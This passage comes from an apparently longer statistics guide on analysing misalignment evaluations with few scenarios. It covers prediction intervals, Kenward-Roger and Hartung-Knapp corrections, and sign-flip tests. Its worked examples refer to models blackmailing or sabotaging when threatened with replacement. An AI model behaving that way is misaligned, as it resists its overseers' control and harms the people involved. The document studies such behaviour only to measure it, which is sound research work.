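Here m is the average of the scenario results, SE is its standard error, tau is the estimated between-scenario standard deviation, and t is the multiplier from the t distribution. *pimeta* (2021), which describes software for such intervals, notes that a reader can compute this interval from the summary figures in a published meta-analysis. For Gemini, m is -0.62, tau is 1.79 and SE is 0.73, so the square root is 1.94. With t = 2.57, the interval runs from -5.6 to 4.4 in log-odds, or 0.4% to 98.7%.

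Most of that width would remain even with unlimited scenarios. SE would then be zero and the multiplier 1.96, but the interval would still run from 2% to 95% if tau really is 1.79. The average can have a narrow error bar even when the range is this wide. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* recommends prediction intervals as a more complete summary than the average alone.

Statisticians disagree about the degrees of freedom for t. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter used J-2 in 2009. RevMan, the Cochrane organisation's software for writing medical reviews, uses J-1, according to Cochrane's *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan*. With six scenarios the choice hardly matters, since J-2 gives 0.2% to 99.2% for Gemini. With three scenarios, using J-2 instead of J-1 leaves one degree of freedom and raises the multiplier from 4.3 to 12.7.

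Under the two-level model, J-1 is the correct choice for studies with many rollouts. When s is negligible, the scenario results are draws from the same normal distribution as the next result, and S² has exactly J-1 degrees of freedom. J-2 is an approximation for meta-analyses, where s is often large.

Gemini's six scenarios allow a rough check. There are 20 ways to pick three of them, and forecasting the other three from each set gives 60 forecasts. The J-1 intervals contain the actual rate in 55 of the 60, and the J-2 intervals in all 60. Four of the five misses are forecasts for agentic misalignment, the scenario with the 92% rate. Since all the forecasts reuse the same six numbers, 55 out of 60 is compatible with the intended 95%. This success is not very impressive, because the J-1 interval runs from below 1% to above 99% for 15 of the 20 sets.

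The dispute also matters less than what happens when the estimate of tau is zero. The prediction interval then collapses to the interval for the average. With six scenarios and a true tau equal to s, the collapsed interval contains the new scenario's true effect only 64% of the time with J-1, or 67% with J-2.

Newer methods account for uncertainty about tau, so the interval can't collapse when tau is estimated as zero. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, find in simulations that their intervals typically reach 95% coverage with more than three studies, and that methods that ignore this uncertainty typically fall below that. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) reports better coverage than conventional intervals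 for a generally modest increase in width. Both methods address intervals that are too narrow, but Gemini's interval is wide because the six scenarios gave very different results, and better coverage won't make it more useful as a forecast.

### The rule of five levels

Analysts with three or four groups often hear that they have too few for a random effect and should use fixed effects. Gomes quotes several sources for this rule, including a widely used textbook in which Gelman and Hill say that fewer than about five groups usually don't contain enough information to estimate the variation between groups accurately. The quoted passages are about estimating the variance, but Gomes finds that authors and reviewers also apply the rule to studies where the variance is not of interest and the random effect only accounts for the similarity of measurements from the same group.

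The rule applied in a 2021 mailing-list thread, *Estimation of variance components in random- and mixed-effects models*. A biologist with three cohorts wanted to know how much of the variation in offspring came from differences between cohorts. Thierry Onkelinx, a statistician, replied that three were too few.

The number five has no special justification. Oberpriller and colleagues found recommendations of five or eight groups in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. The chi-square intervals for tau also narrow gradually as the number of scenarios increases, with no abrupt change at five.

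With so few groups, fixed effects have several advantages. The analyst needs no estimate of tau and no assumption about the shape of its distribution, and the intervals are much narrower. *Fixed-effects model* (Lin, Tong and colleagues, 2020) argues that this makes fixed effects the most convincing choice for meta-analyses of few studies. Such meta-analyses are common, since the median one in a large medical database had three studies. One of the paper's examples combines three studies of statins in older people, with risk ratios for major vascular events of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.77. A random-effects analysis gives an average of 0.88, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.04, which includes 1 (no effect). A fixed-effects analysis gives 0.89, with an interval from 0.83 to 0.95.

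The fixed-effects and random-effects estimates are nearly identical, but the fixed-effects interval is less than half as wide. Lin and colleagues consider random-effects intervals often too wide to be useful, and they acknowledge that fixed-effects conclusions apply only to the observed studies. The fixed-effects interval is narrower because it leaves out the differences between studies, so it can't support a claim about what a fourth study would find.

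Oberpriller and colleagues advise analysts to start with a mixed model however few groups there are, and to switch to fixed effects only after a singular fit. This kept false positives low in their simulations. But for the fixed-effects analysis, they computed the average effect and its standard error by bootstrapping (repeated random resampling) from the individual mountains' effects, which probably made the standard error include some of the variation between mountains. A plain fixed-effects average has a standard error of √(s²/J), which leaves that variation out. A misalignment researcher who used it to draw conclusions about scenarios in general would get the same 16% and 55% false-positive rates as with the common-effect model.

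The claim a researcher wants to make is therefore a better guide to choosing a model than the number of scenarios. A researcher who wants to report a threat's effect in each scenario can use fixed effects with either four scenarios or forty.

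## What the Kenward-Roger correction repairs

To report one average effect for scenarios in general, an analyst needs a standard error that includes tau. Suppose a study runs four scenarios with and without a threat of replacement, and the threat raises the log-odds of misbehaviour by 1.6, 1.1, 2.0 and 0.1. Each effect has a within-scenario error s of 0.2. The four effects have an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation S of 0.82, so the standard error of their average is 0.82/√4, or 0.41.

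The standard error is estimated from only four numbers, so it has three degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 3.18. This gives an interval from -0.11 to 2.51 and a p-value of 0.06. Multiplying by 1.96 instead would give an interval from 0.40 to 2.00 and a p-value of 0.003.

The average over these four scenarios alone has a standard error of 0.2/√4 = 0.10 and an interval from 1.00 to 1.40, so the threat clearly mattered in these scenarios.

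The table covers three to six scenarios. Its power columns assume that the true average effect is 1.5 times the standard deviation of scenario results, √(tau² + s²), which is about the ratio in the example.

| Scenarios (J) | Correct multiplier | False positives if the analyst uses 1.96 | Power with the correct multiplier | Power if tau were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 19% | 32% | 74% |
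| 4 | 3.18 | 14% | 53% | 85% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 12% | 71% | 92% |
| 6 | 2.57 | 11% | 83% | 96% |

Not knowing tau reduces power by more than half with three scenarios, but by only about an eighth with six. To be significant, the average effect must be at least 2.5 times S with three scenarios and 1.05 times S with six.

### From the variance estimates to an F test

The example is simple because every scenario has the same s. *Small sample inference for fixed effects from restricted maximum likelihood* (Kenward and Roger, 1997) presents a correction for linear mixed models in general, including those with unequal errors, several predictors or several variances. The formulas below follow the documentation of MixedModelsSmallSample, a Julia package.

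Let y be the list of results and b the list of estimated coefficients, such as an average effect. X is a table with one row per result and one column per coefficient. For a plain average, it is a single column of ones. V is the covariance matrix of the results, which depends on variance parameters such as tau². The coefficients and their covariance matrix Φ are

b = Φ X'V⁻¹y, with Φ = (X'V⁻¹X)⁻¹

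where the prime turns rows into columns. REML first estimates the variance parameters. Standard software then puts these estimates into V and takes standard errors from Φ, as if the variances were known.

Zhu and Lin (2012), in *Comparing Methods of Small Sample Inference for Linear Mixed Models*, distinguish two errors in this procedure. Φ is the right covariance matrix for an analyst who weights the results using the true variances. Real weights come from estimated variances, which makes the coefficients vary more than Φ implies. In addition, Φ computed from estimated variances is a biased estimate of Φ computed from the true ones. The first error always makes standard errors too small, while the second can go either way. Kenward and Roger correct for both by replacing Φ with

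Φ_A = Φ + 2Φ [Σ W_ij (Q_ij - P_i Φ P_j)] Φ

The sum runs over all pairs of variance parameters. W_ij is the estimated covariance between the estimates of parameters i and j, so it measures how uncertain the variances are. If V_i is the derivative of V with respect to parameter i, then

P_i = -X'V⁻¹V_iV⁻¹X and Q_ij = X'V⁻¹V_iV⁻¹V_jV⁻¹X

This version applies when V is a sum of fixed matrices, each multiplied by a variance parameter, as in the two-level model. The correction then either increases a standard error or leaves it unchanged.

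Next comes the reference distribution. Suppose the analyst tests q combinations of coefficients at once, and L has one column for each combination. The usual statistic is

F = (L'b)'(L'Φ_A L)⁻¹(L'b) / q

Kenward and Roger multiply F by a factor λ and compare the result with an F distribution with q and ν degrees of freedom. They choose λ and ν so that the approximate mean and variance of λF match those of the F distribution. In the table, M stands for L(L'ΦL)⁻¹L', and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

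| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| A1 | Σ W_ij tr(MΦP_iΦ) tr(MΦP_jΦ) |
| A2 | Σ W_ij tr(MΦP_iΦMΦP_jΦ) |
| B | (A1 + 6·A2) / (2q) |
| g | ((q+1)·A1 - (q+4)·A2) / ((q+2)·A2) |
| c1, c2, c3 | g, q-g and q+2-g, each divided by 3q + 2(1-g) |
| Approximate mean of F, E | 1 / (1 - A2/q) |
| Approximate variance of F, U | (2/q)·(1 + c1·B) / ((1 - c2·B)²·(1 - c3·B)) |
| Degrees of freedom, ν | 4 + (q+2)/(q·ρ - 1), where ρ = U/(2E²) |
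| Scale factor, λ | ν / (E·(ν-2)) |

Most of this disappears when the analyst tests a single coefficient. With q = 1, A1 and A2 are equal, λ is 1 and ν is 2/A1. Written out, that is

ν = 2h² / (Σ W_ij h_i h_j)

where h is the estimated variance of the coefficient and h_i is its derivative with respect to variance parameter i. The denominator is approximately the variance of h itself. The more uncertain the standard error, the fewer degrees of freedom it gets.

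The older Satterthwaite method, which adapts a 1946 result by Franklin Satterthwaite, also uses this formula. It changes the degrees of freedom but not Φ. For a single coefficient, the two methods therefore use the same degrees of freedom and differ only in the standard error.

### Why equal errors reduce it to a t test

Suppose every scenario has the same s, and write T for tau² + s². Only T matters for the average, so there is one variance parameter. Then

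Φ = T/J, P = -J/T², Q = J/T³ and W = 2T²/(J-1)

The term in brackets is Q - P²Φ = J/T³ - J/T³ = 0, so the standard error doesn't change. Equal errors give every scenario the same weight whatever tau is, and estimating tau therefore adds no error to the average. Since h is T/J and its derivative is 1/J,

ν = 2(T/J)² / ((1/J)² · 2T²/(J-1)) = J-1

Kenward-Roger, Satterthwaite, an ordinary t test on the scenario effects and the Hartung-Knapp method from meta-analysis all give the interval from -0.11 to 2.51. The four methods agree except when the estimate of tau is zero, a case discussed below. If the effects are normally distributed, the t test is exact even with three scenarios.

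The correction to the standard error matters when the scenarios' standard errors differ. Suppose the fourth scenario had far fewer rollouts, so that its s was 0.8 instead of 0.2. REML would then give it less weight, and the average would rise to 1.43, with an uncorrected standard error of 0.283. The correction would raise that standard error by 4%, to 0.294, and the degrees of freedom would fall from 3 to 2.4. Most of the widening of the interval would still come from the t multiplier, which is about 3.6.

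In more complicated designs the standard error can need a larger correction. Zhu and Lin simulated 24 patients on three treatments, each measured four times, with a different variance each time. The uncorrected variance of the treatment effect was 23% too low, and a test that should have given 5% false positives gave 11.7%. Satterthwaite's method reduced this to 9.5%, and Kenward-Roger to 6.4%.

### The model has to let the effect vary

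The degrees of freedom depend on how each predictor varies. One of MixedModelsSmallSample's examples is an industrial experiment with ten blocks of five runs, in which two factors stay constant within each block and two change from run to run. The factors that change get about 31 degrees of freedom and remain highly significant, while the constant factors get about four. The p-value of a curvature term for one of the constant factors rises from 0.022 to 0.083, although the term's standard error hardly changes.

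The Kenward-Roger correction accounts for uncertainty in the variances that a model includes, but it can't add one that the analyst left out. This can mislead a misalignment researcher who varies a threat within each scenario but omits the random slope. The model then treats the threat as a factor that changes from run to run, and the correction gives it hundreds or thousands of degrees of freedom. In the four-effect example, such a model would still give an interval from 1.00 to 1.40.

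Adding every possible random slope doesn't solve the problem either. A model with a baseline and 12 manipulations that all vary between scenarios, with any correlations between them, has 91 between-scenario variances and covariances. *Differences of Type I error rates for ANOVA and Multilevel-Linear-Models* (Haverkamp and Beauducel, 2019) tested a similarly flexible model on 15 to 30 people measured 9 or 12 times. The model had a separate variance for every occasion and a separate covariance for every pair of occasions, which makes 45 parameters for 9 measurements and 78 for 12. With fewer than 30 people, the Kenward-Roger correction didn't bring the false positive rate down to 5%.

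### Simulations with few groups

Political scientists have the same problem when they compare a handful of countries with large surveys in each. According to *Multilevel Analysis with Few Clusters* (2021), by Elff, Heisig and colleagues, a widely cited 2013 simulation by Stegmueller found that maximum likelihood gave biased coefficients and much too narrow intervals with fewer than 20 countries. Elff and colleagues repeated the simulation with 5 to 30 countries and 500 people in each.

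They found that the apparent bias in the coefficients was mostly noise. It shrank when they ran 10,000 replications instead of 1,000, and with independent random seeds it was positive as often as negative. They also prove that linear models should have no bias. If every random deviation changed sign, the variance estimates and hence the weights would stay the same, but the error in the coefficient would change sign. Errors in either direction are therefore equally likely, however bad the variance estimates are.

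The intervals were too narrow, and Elff and colleagues fixed them by using REML instead of maximum likelihood and a t distribution with J - l - 1 degrees of freedom, where l is the number of predictors that vary only between countries. Neither change was enough alone. In their simulations, Satterthwaite's method gave almost the same coverage as this simple rule for the degrees of freedom.

For the average of four scenario effects with a negligible s, the false-positive rates follow directly from the t distribution.

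| Variance estimate | Multiplier 1.96 | Multiplier 3.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 19% | 7% |
| REML | 14% | 5% |

Elff and colleagues also re-analysed a survey of support for the European Union, with 10,777 people in 14 countries. The original model had four country-level predictors, which leaves nine degrees of freedom. For one of these predictors, trade within the EU, maximum likelihood with a normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.012. REML with a t distribution gives 0.076, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

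McNeish and Stapleton (2016), in *Modeling Clustered Data with Very Few Clusters*, compared 12 methods on a model with more predictors than most simulations use. McNeish's (2015) dissertation, *Modeling Clustered Data with Few Clusters*, gives detailed results for the same 12 methods. The simulated data resemble a school trial with 4, 8, 10 or 14 classrooms, in which whole classrooms receive a treatment. With eight classrooms, Kenward-Roger intervals for the treatment effect had 93% coverage, compared with 88% or 89% for maximum likelihood. With four classrooms, Kenward-Roger coverage was only 80% to 82%.

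This apparently serious failure may have a simple cause. McNeish gave the treatment a "50:50 prevalence". If that means a separate coin flip for each classroom, all four classrooms would be assigned to the same condition in about one data set out of eight, leaving no treatment effect to estimate. If the software returned zero for the effect in those cases, overall coverage would be about 83% even if the intervals in the other data sets had exactly 95% coverage. Two other results fit this explanation. The estimated treatment effect was 10% to 15% too small with four classrooms, and coverage was also only 80% to 84% for interactions between the treatment and pupils' characteristics, which should depend much less on the number of classrooms. These results are therefore weak evidence against using the correction with four groups.

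The correction also reduced power in McNeish's simulations. With eight classrooms, the corrected test detected the treatment effect in 29% to 35% of data sets, compared with 35% to 47% for REML without the correction. Some of that difference arose because the uncorrected intervals were slightly too narrow, which inflated the detection rate.

*Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* (Nugent and Kleinman, 2021) tested a larger set of designs, all with at least 10 clusters. It combined 10 to 100 clusters with 3 to 50 people in each and seven levels of between-cluster variance, and simulated 10,000 data sets for every combination. Every design was balanced, and Kenward-Roger and Satterthwaite gave indistinguishable results, as the algebra predicts. Neither gave too many false positives, but both gave too few when there were only a few small clusters that were similar to each other.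 The false positive rate of an ordinary t test on the cluster averages stayed close to 5% in every combination.

### The estimate of tau is no better than before

Kenward-Roger doesn't change the REML estimate of tau. In McNeish's simulations with four classrooms, the median estimate of the between-classroom variance was 20% to 31% too low, with or without the correction. For the four effects in the example, REML estimates tau at 0.80, and the chi-square interval runs from 0.42 to 3.1. A forecast for a fifth scenario, with the same three degrees of freedom, runs from -1.6 to 4.0. The correction accounts for this uncertainty in the interval for the average but doesn't reduce it.

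Even when a 95% interval has correct overall coverage, its chance of missing the true average depends heavily on whether S happens to be low. In 32% of four-scenario studies, S is less than 71% of the true standard deviation. The t interval misses the true average in about 15% of these studies and in only 0.4% of the others. The overall miss rate is 5%, but nearly all the misses come from studies in which the scenarios happened to give unusually similar effects. A reader who trusts a result more because the four effects were similar may therefore be favoring the studies whose intervals are most likely to be wrong.

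In the extreme case, REML estimates tau as exactly zero. This would happen if the four effects were 1.3, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2, again with an s of 0.2. The standard error would then be s/√4, or 0.10, and the interval would depend on how the software counts degrees of freedom. If the software drops the between-scenario variance from the calculation, it uses the residual degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of rollouts, and the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.40. If it keeps three degrees of freedom, the interval runs from 0.88 to 1.52.

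In Nugent and Kleinman's simulations, the estimated degrees of freedom matched the number of clusters in some data sets and the number of people in others. Which one results can depend on whether the program works with tau or tau². The derivative of tau² with respect to tau is 2·tau, which is zero when tau is zero, so the between-scenario variance drops out of the formula for the degrees of freedom, ν. If the program works with tau², the derivative is always 1, and ν stays at J-1 when W comes from the expected information. MixedModelsSmallSample offers both versions.

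With four scenarios, many rollouts and tau equal to s, 32% of studies give a zero estimate. Switching to residual degrees of freedom produces false positives in about one in six of those studies, and the overall false positive rate is 5.5%. Keeping three degrees of freedom lowers the overall rate to about 1% but also reduces power. With the switch, the overall rate stays between 3% and 6% whatever tau is, so the procedure looks sound in a simulation that checks only that rate, even though the rate among studies with a zero estimate can be much higher.

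Simulations can also hide the problem by excluding such data sets. McNeish excluded fits with a degenerate variance estimate, which made up 13% to 25% of the REML fits with four classrooms. In a balanced design, an analyst whose software reports a variance estimate of zero can avoid the problem by running the t test on the scenario effects, because that test uses S without splitting it into tau and s.

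### Yes/no outcomes

Kenward and Roger derived their correction for normally distributed outcomes, whereas most misalignment studies record whether the model misbehaved in each rollout. A logistic mixed model has no simple formula for the likelihood, and the variance of a yes/no outcome depends on its mean. The usual workaround is to replace each outcome y, which is 1 or 0, with an artificial continuous one:

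z = log(p/(1-p)) + (y - p) / (p·(1-p))

Here p is the model's current estimate of the probability of misbehaviour. The software treats z as a normal outcome with variance 1/(p·(1-p)), fits a linear mixed model by a form of REML, updates p and repeats until the estimates converge. This method is called pseudo-likelihood or penalised quasi-likelihood. Kenward-Roger can be applied to the final fit because it is an ordinary linear mixed model.

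Elff and colleagues point out that the accuracy of this approximation depends on the number of observations per group, not the number of groups. This should suit misalignment studies, which have few scenarios but many rollouts. The exception is a scenario with a rate near 0% or 100%. A hundred rollouts at a 1% rate contain about one bad outcome, so the approximation is poor however many scenarios there are.

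In an example from Zhu and Lin, eight clinics each tested two treatments and recorded outcomes as favourable or unfavourable. Their model lets the treatment effect vary between clinics, as a misalignment study should let the effect of a threat vary between scenarios. The p-value for the treatment is 0.024 without a small-sample correction and 0.099 with the Kenward-Roger correction.

The simulation closest to a misalignment study is again by Elff and colleagues, who also generated yes/no outcomes for as few as five countries with 500 people each. They used a probit model, which is very similar to a logistic one. As in the linear case, accurate intervals required both a REML-type estimate and the t distribution. They used the J - l - 1 rule for the degrees of freedom because their software had no Satterthwaite option for such models.

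Other simulations suggest that Kenward-Roger is more likely to be too cautious than too lenient when outcomes aren't normally distributed. *Use of between-within degrees of freedom as an alternative to the Kenward–Roger* (Staggs and Feldman, 2021) describes an earlier study by Li and Redden of yes/no outcomes in 10 or 20 clusters. In that study, Kenward-Roger gave too few false positives, especially when clusters differed in size, and basing the degrees of freedom on the number of clusters generally worked better. Thompson et al. (2022) simulated yes/no outcomes in trials with 8 to 30 clusters, which is still more than most misalignment studies have.

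Staggs and Feldman's own simulations used counts, such as the number of symptoms a patient has. With 5 to 20 clusters and only 3 to 12 observations in each on average, Kenward-Roger intervals had 93% to 97% coverage. Intervals that used uncorrected standard errors and degrees of freedom based on the number of clusters did about equally well. But when successive measurements of the same patient were correlated, some Kenward-Roger intervals averaged more than three times the length of the simpler ones, with no gain in coverage. None of these simulations of yes/no outcomes or counts used fewer than five clusters.

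Software is another obstacle, since Elff and colleagues knew of only one package, SAS, that offered either correction for logistic and probit mixed models. *Small Sample Methods for Multilevel Modeling*, a tutorial on REML and Kenward-Roger, warns that some programs, including Stata and Mplus, report tests that assume an infinitely large sample. An analyst who fits a logistic model by maximum likelihood can still manually replace 1.96 with the multiplier for J-1 degrees of freedom. With four scenarios, this reduces the false positive rate from about 19% to 7%, and the remaining excess comes from the low variance estimate.

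### The correction assumes a sample of scenarios

A t distribution allows for an unlucky draw of scenarios, but not for a team that kept only the ones that worked. Suppose the true effects of a threat are normally distributed around zero, and a team discards every draft scenario with a negative measured effect. A t test would then be significant in 20% of studies that use three of the remaining scenarios and 40% of studies that use four. The figure for four comes from the case without selection, where all four effects are positive by chance in one study out of 16, or 6.25%. The test gives a significant positive result in 2.5% of studies, and all four effects are positive in every one of them, so these studies make up 40% of the 6.25%.

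Going from three selected scenarios to four doubles the false-positive rate, because the test treats each additional positive effect as new evidence.

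## Methods that use one number per scenario

An analyst without software for correcting a logistic mixed model can work in two stages, first reducing each scenario to an estimated effect d_j and its standard error s_j, then combining these J pairs of numbers without returning to the rollouts. Seide, Röver and Friede (2018), in *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*, note that meta-analysts commonly work this way because publications usually give effects and standard errors but not data on individual patients.

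Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 100 rollouts without a threat and in 50 of 100 with it. The effect is the difference in log-odds, 1.39. Its standard error is the square root of 1/20 + 1/80 + 1/50 + 1/50, or 0.32. This method works badly when one of the four counts is close to zero. Bender, Friede and colleagues (2018) warn in *Methods for evidence synthesis in the case of very few studies* that combining such summaries can perform very poorly for rare events, and they prefer logistic models that use the counts directly.

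### The Hartung-Knapp interval

The second stage takes a weighted average of the effects:

m = Σ w_j·d_j / Σ w_j, with w_j = 1/(s_j² + tau²)

The analyst puts an estimate of tau into the weights. The standard method then treats that estimate as the truth and reports m ± 1.96·√(1/Σ w_j). Hartung and Knapp, and independently Sidik and Jonkman, replaced 1.96 with the t multiplier for J-1 degrees of freedom and rescaled the standard error:

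q = Σ w_j·(d_j - m)² / (J-1)

m ± t·√(q / Σ w_j)

The factor q compares how much the effects differ with how much they should differ if the estimate of tau were right. When every scenario has the same s, the standard error √(q / Σ w_j) reduces to S/√J regardless of the estimate of tau, and the interval is the ordinary t interval.

The method is now commonly recommended. The tutorial *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* advises authors to use it instead of the standard method, especially when scenarios or studies differ. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, also think it may be a suitable replacement, but they want analysts to report conventional results alongside it.

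The Hartung-Knapp interval can be too narrow when the effects agree closely. Suppose three scenarios give effects of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, each with an s of 0.2. The estimate of tau is zero and S is 0.01, so the Hartung-Knapp interval is 0.51 ± 0.025. An analyst who assumed that tau was zero would report 0.51 ± 0.23. Rollout error alone should make the three effects differ far more than they do, so the Hartung-Knapp interval is this narrow only because the effects agree by luck.

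Agreement this close would occur in only about one study in 400 even if tau were zero. Milder cases are common. If tau really is zero, 19% of studies with three scenarios and equal errors produce a Hartung-Knapp interval shorter than the one that assumes a tau of zero. The figure is 10% if tau equals s.

Knapp and Hartung later proposed fixing this by replacing q with the larger of q and 1, which keeps the standard error from falling below the value that the weights imply. In the example, the modified interval is 0.51 ± 0.50, twenty times as wide as the unmodified one.

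The choice of interval can decide whether a result is significant. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, re-analysed three studies of a genetic variant in children with arthritis. The estimate of tau was zero and q was 0.31. The standard and Hartung-Knapp intervals both excluded zero, while the modified interval included it. An interval for tau ran up to 0.33, a value at which 90% of the variance in the results would come from differences between studies.

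The modification makes the interval conservative when errors are equal and effects are normally distributed, because the unmodified interval already has exactly 95% coverage in that case. The misleadingly short intervals are among the 5% that miss, so widening them pushes coverage above 95%. With three scenarios, the modified interval has about 98.6% coverage if tau is twice s and 99.9% if tau equals s. If tau is much larger than s, the two intervals are nearly always the same. For rates with a tau of 1.5 and an s of 0.25, they would differ in about 3% of three-scenario studies.

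### Coverage with few or unequal studies

Coverage is exact only when the errors are equal. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, simulated meta-analyses of 2 to 20 trials in which the true average effect was zero, with 10,000 repetitions per design. In some designs all trials were the same size, and in others one trial was ten times as large as the rest. The table shows coverage calculated from their error rates for continuous outcomes. Each range spans different trial sizes and values of tau from about 0.6 to 3 times s.

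| Studies | Hartung-Knapp, equal sizes | Hartung-Knapp, one large study | Standard method, equal sizes | Standard method, one large study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4–95.3% | 89.3–92.9% | 82.5–94.1% | 77.9–86.3% |
| 4 | 94.5–95.5% | 89.5–94.1% | 85.8–94.4% | 82.7–87.4% |
| 5 | 94.5–95.3% | 90.1–94.7% | 87.3–94.3% | 85.5–88.4% |
| 10 | 94.4–95.2% | 91.2–94.7% | 91.2–94.4% | 90.0–91.5% |

When the studies are the same size, Hartung-Knapp works as well with three studies as with ten, but one large study can double its error rate. If the estimate of tau is zero, a study ten times as large as each of two others gets 83% of the weight. The average then depends mostly on that study, but the t multiplier is still based on two degrees of freedom.

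IntHout and colleagues also applied both methods to 689 meta-analyses from the Cochrane database. The standard method gave 315 significant results, and 79 of these were no longer significant with Hartung-Knapp. Among meta-analyses with at most five studies of very different sizes, 27 of 50 significant results lost significance.

Röver and colleagues tested the modification with the same simulation design. The modification kept error rates from rising far above 5% whatever the balance of study sizes, but it was very conservative with few studies. They recommend it when there are few studies and their standard errors differ. Seide and colleagues simulated yes/no outcomes, which are closer to misalignment data. When there were few studies and the studies' true effects differed, standard intervals mostly had less than 95% coverage, falling to 40% in some extreme designs. The t-based adjustments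 improved coverage, but the intervals were sometimes too wide to support any conclusion.

Even if a misalignment team gives every scenario the same number of rollouts, the standard errors can differ widely. With 100 rollouts, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.20 at a rate of 50% and about 1.0 at a rate of 1%. The scenario with the 1% rate is therefore like a study with one twenty-fifth as many participants. How much this matters depends on the estimate of tau. If it is 1.5, the scenario with the 50% rate gets only 1.4 times the weight of the other, but if it is zero, it gets 25 times the weight.

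An unweighted t test on the scenario effects avoids this problem. When the effects are normally distributed around zero, its false positive rate at the 5% level never exceeds 5%, however unequal the errors are. Even when one scenario's effect is pure noise and the others are almost exactly zero, the t statistic is close to 1 in size, far from significant. The test loses power, though, because it gives a very noisy scenario as much influence as a precise one.

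Henmi, Hattori and Friede (2020), in *A confidence interval robust to publication bias for random-effects meta-analysis*, keep the weights that would be right if tau were zero, but widen the interval to allow for a positive tau. They use these weights to give small studies less influence, because journals are less likely to publish small studies with disappointing results. This weighting is unlikely to help with discarded scenario drafts. A team that drops a draft because the model behaved well in it isn't selecting on the number of rollouts, so the surviving scenarios can all be equally precise and equally biased.

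### Two to four studies

Bender and colleagues reviewed the available methods for two to four studies and concluded that none is satisfactory in all cases. The standard method produces too many false positives, while Hartung-Knapp accounts correctly for the uncertainty about tau but has very low power. For example, in each of three trials of sipuleucel-T, a prostate cancer treatment, significantly more patients had a fever with the treatment than without it, yet the Hartung-Knapp interval for the average effect was very wide.

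They suggest that when all the studies are significant in the same direction, an analyst can conclude that the effect exists without estimating its size. That conclusion is reasonable for the studies themselves, but not for the average over untested ones, which the wide interval describes.

Huang and colleagues, whose diabetes example showed how misleading an estimated tau of zero can be, propose splitting every study into two subgroups, such as men and women, to get more information from each study. Their method estimates tau from the 2J subgroup results and again from the J study results, then keeps the larger estimate. If the subgroup estimate is larger, the interval uses 2J-1 degrees of freedom instead of J-1. The analyst can choose different subgroups in different studies and should prefer those that differ most, because the aim is to avoid underestimating tau.

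With two studies, the subgroup method can give a much narrower interval than Hartung-Knapp. In two trials of an inhaled antibiotic, the hazard ratio was 0.68, and the Hartung-Knapp interval ran from 0.03 to 15.9. The subgroup method gave 0.26 to 1.80, or 0.22 to 2.13 with a version that corrects for a downward bias in the subgroup estimate. In simulations with two studies, the method's coverage was generally above 97%, and it gave an estimate of zero much less often than standard estimators. Its intervals were shorter than those from Hartung-Knapp when tau was at least 0.5, but the difference shrank as the number of studies grew.

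Variants of a scenario could serve as subgroups in a misalignment study, but the extra degrees of freedom would be hard to justify, because two variants of a blackmail scenario reveal little about how blackmail differs from sabotage. With many rollouts, even small real differences between variants make the bias-corrected version switch to 2J-1 degrees of freedom. For three scenarios, the multiplier then falls from 4.30 to 2.57. If variants differ much less than scenarios do, the standard error hardly changes, and the false positive rate is about 12%. Huang and colleagues' simulations didn't include this case, because their studies were small enough for s to matter.

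### Sign-flip tests

A sign-flip test doesn't require estimating tau or assuming a normal distribution. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, explain it with data on households before and after a policy change. If changes are symmetric around zero, a change of +3 is as likely as one of -3, so flipping signs at random produces data as likely as the real data.

To apply the test to scenarios, the analyst calculates the average effect, recalculates it for every possible combination of plus and minus signs, and counts how many of these averages are at least as large in absolute value as the observed one. That proportion is the p-value. J scenarios have 2^J combinations. The observed combination and the one with every sign reversed always count, so the count is at least two.

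| Scenarios (J) | Sign combinations | Smallest possible two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |

With five or fewer scenarios, no result can be significant at the 5% level. The four effects from the previous section's main example (1.6, 1.1, 2.0 and 0.1) give the minimum p-value of 0.125, as would four effects of 100. With six scenarios, the result is significant only if all six effects have the same sign. If the true average is 1.5 times the standard deviation of the scenario results, this happens in 66% of studies, while the t test reaches significance in 83%. Cahoon and Martin similarly consider permutation-based exact methods for meta-analysis overly conservative unless there are many studies.

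Their alternative compares how well different values of the average fit the data, using the best-fitting tau for each. It then simulates how large the differences in fit would be by chance. It performed better than existing methods in their simulations. When s is negligible, though, the comparison depends only on the t statistic, so the method would give a misalignment study with many rollouts the ordinary t interval.

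The analyst has to flip the signs of all the rollouts in a scenario together. Flipping them individually would give very many combinations and very small p-values, but it would treat the rollouts as independent evidence about scenarios in general. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) describes the corresponding test for clustered data, which flips the signs of all the errors in a cluster together. With a fixed number of clusters, that test is valid only if the errors are symmetric around zero.

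The test can give a false positive if the effects are not distributed symmetrically. Suppose a threat raises the log-odds of misbehaviour by 0.2 in 90% of scenarios and lowers them by 1.8 in the other 10%, so the average effect is zero. Then 53% of studies with six scenarios would include none of the rare type. In those studies, with enough rollouts, all six effects would be positive and the test would be significant. The t test would fail in the same way, because six nearly identical effects give a very small S.

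The signs also give a lower limit for the share of scenarios in which the threat raises misbehaviour, without involving the average effect. If the threat raises misbehaviour in every scenario of an unselected sample, the 95% lower limit for that share is 37% with three scenarios and 61% with six. The calculation assumes only that the scenarios are independent draws and that each has enough rollouts to establish the direction of its effect.

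### Why resampling three scenarios fails

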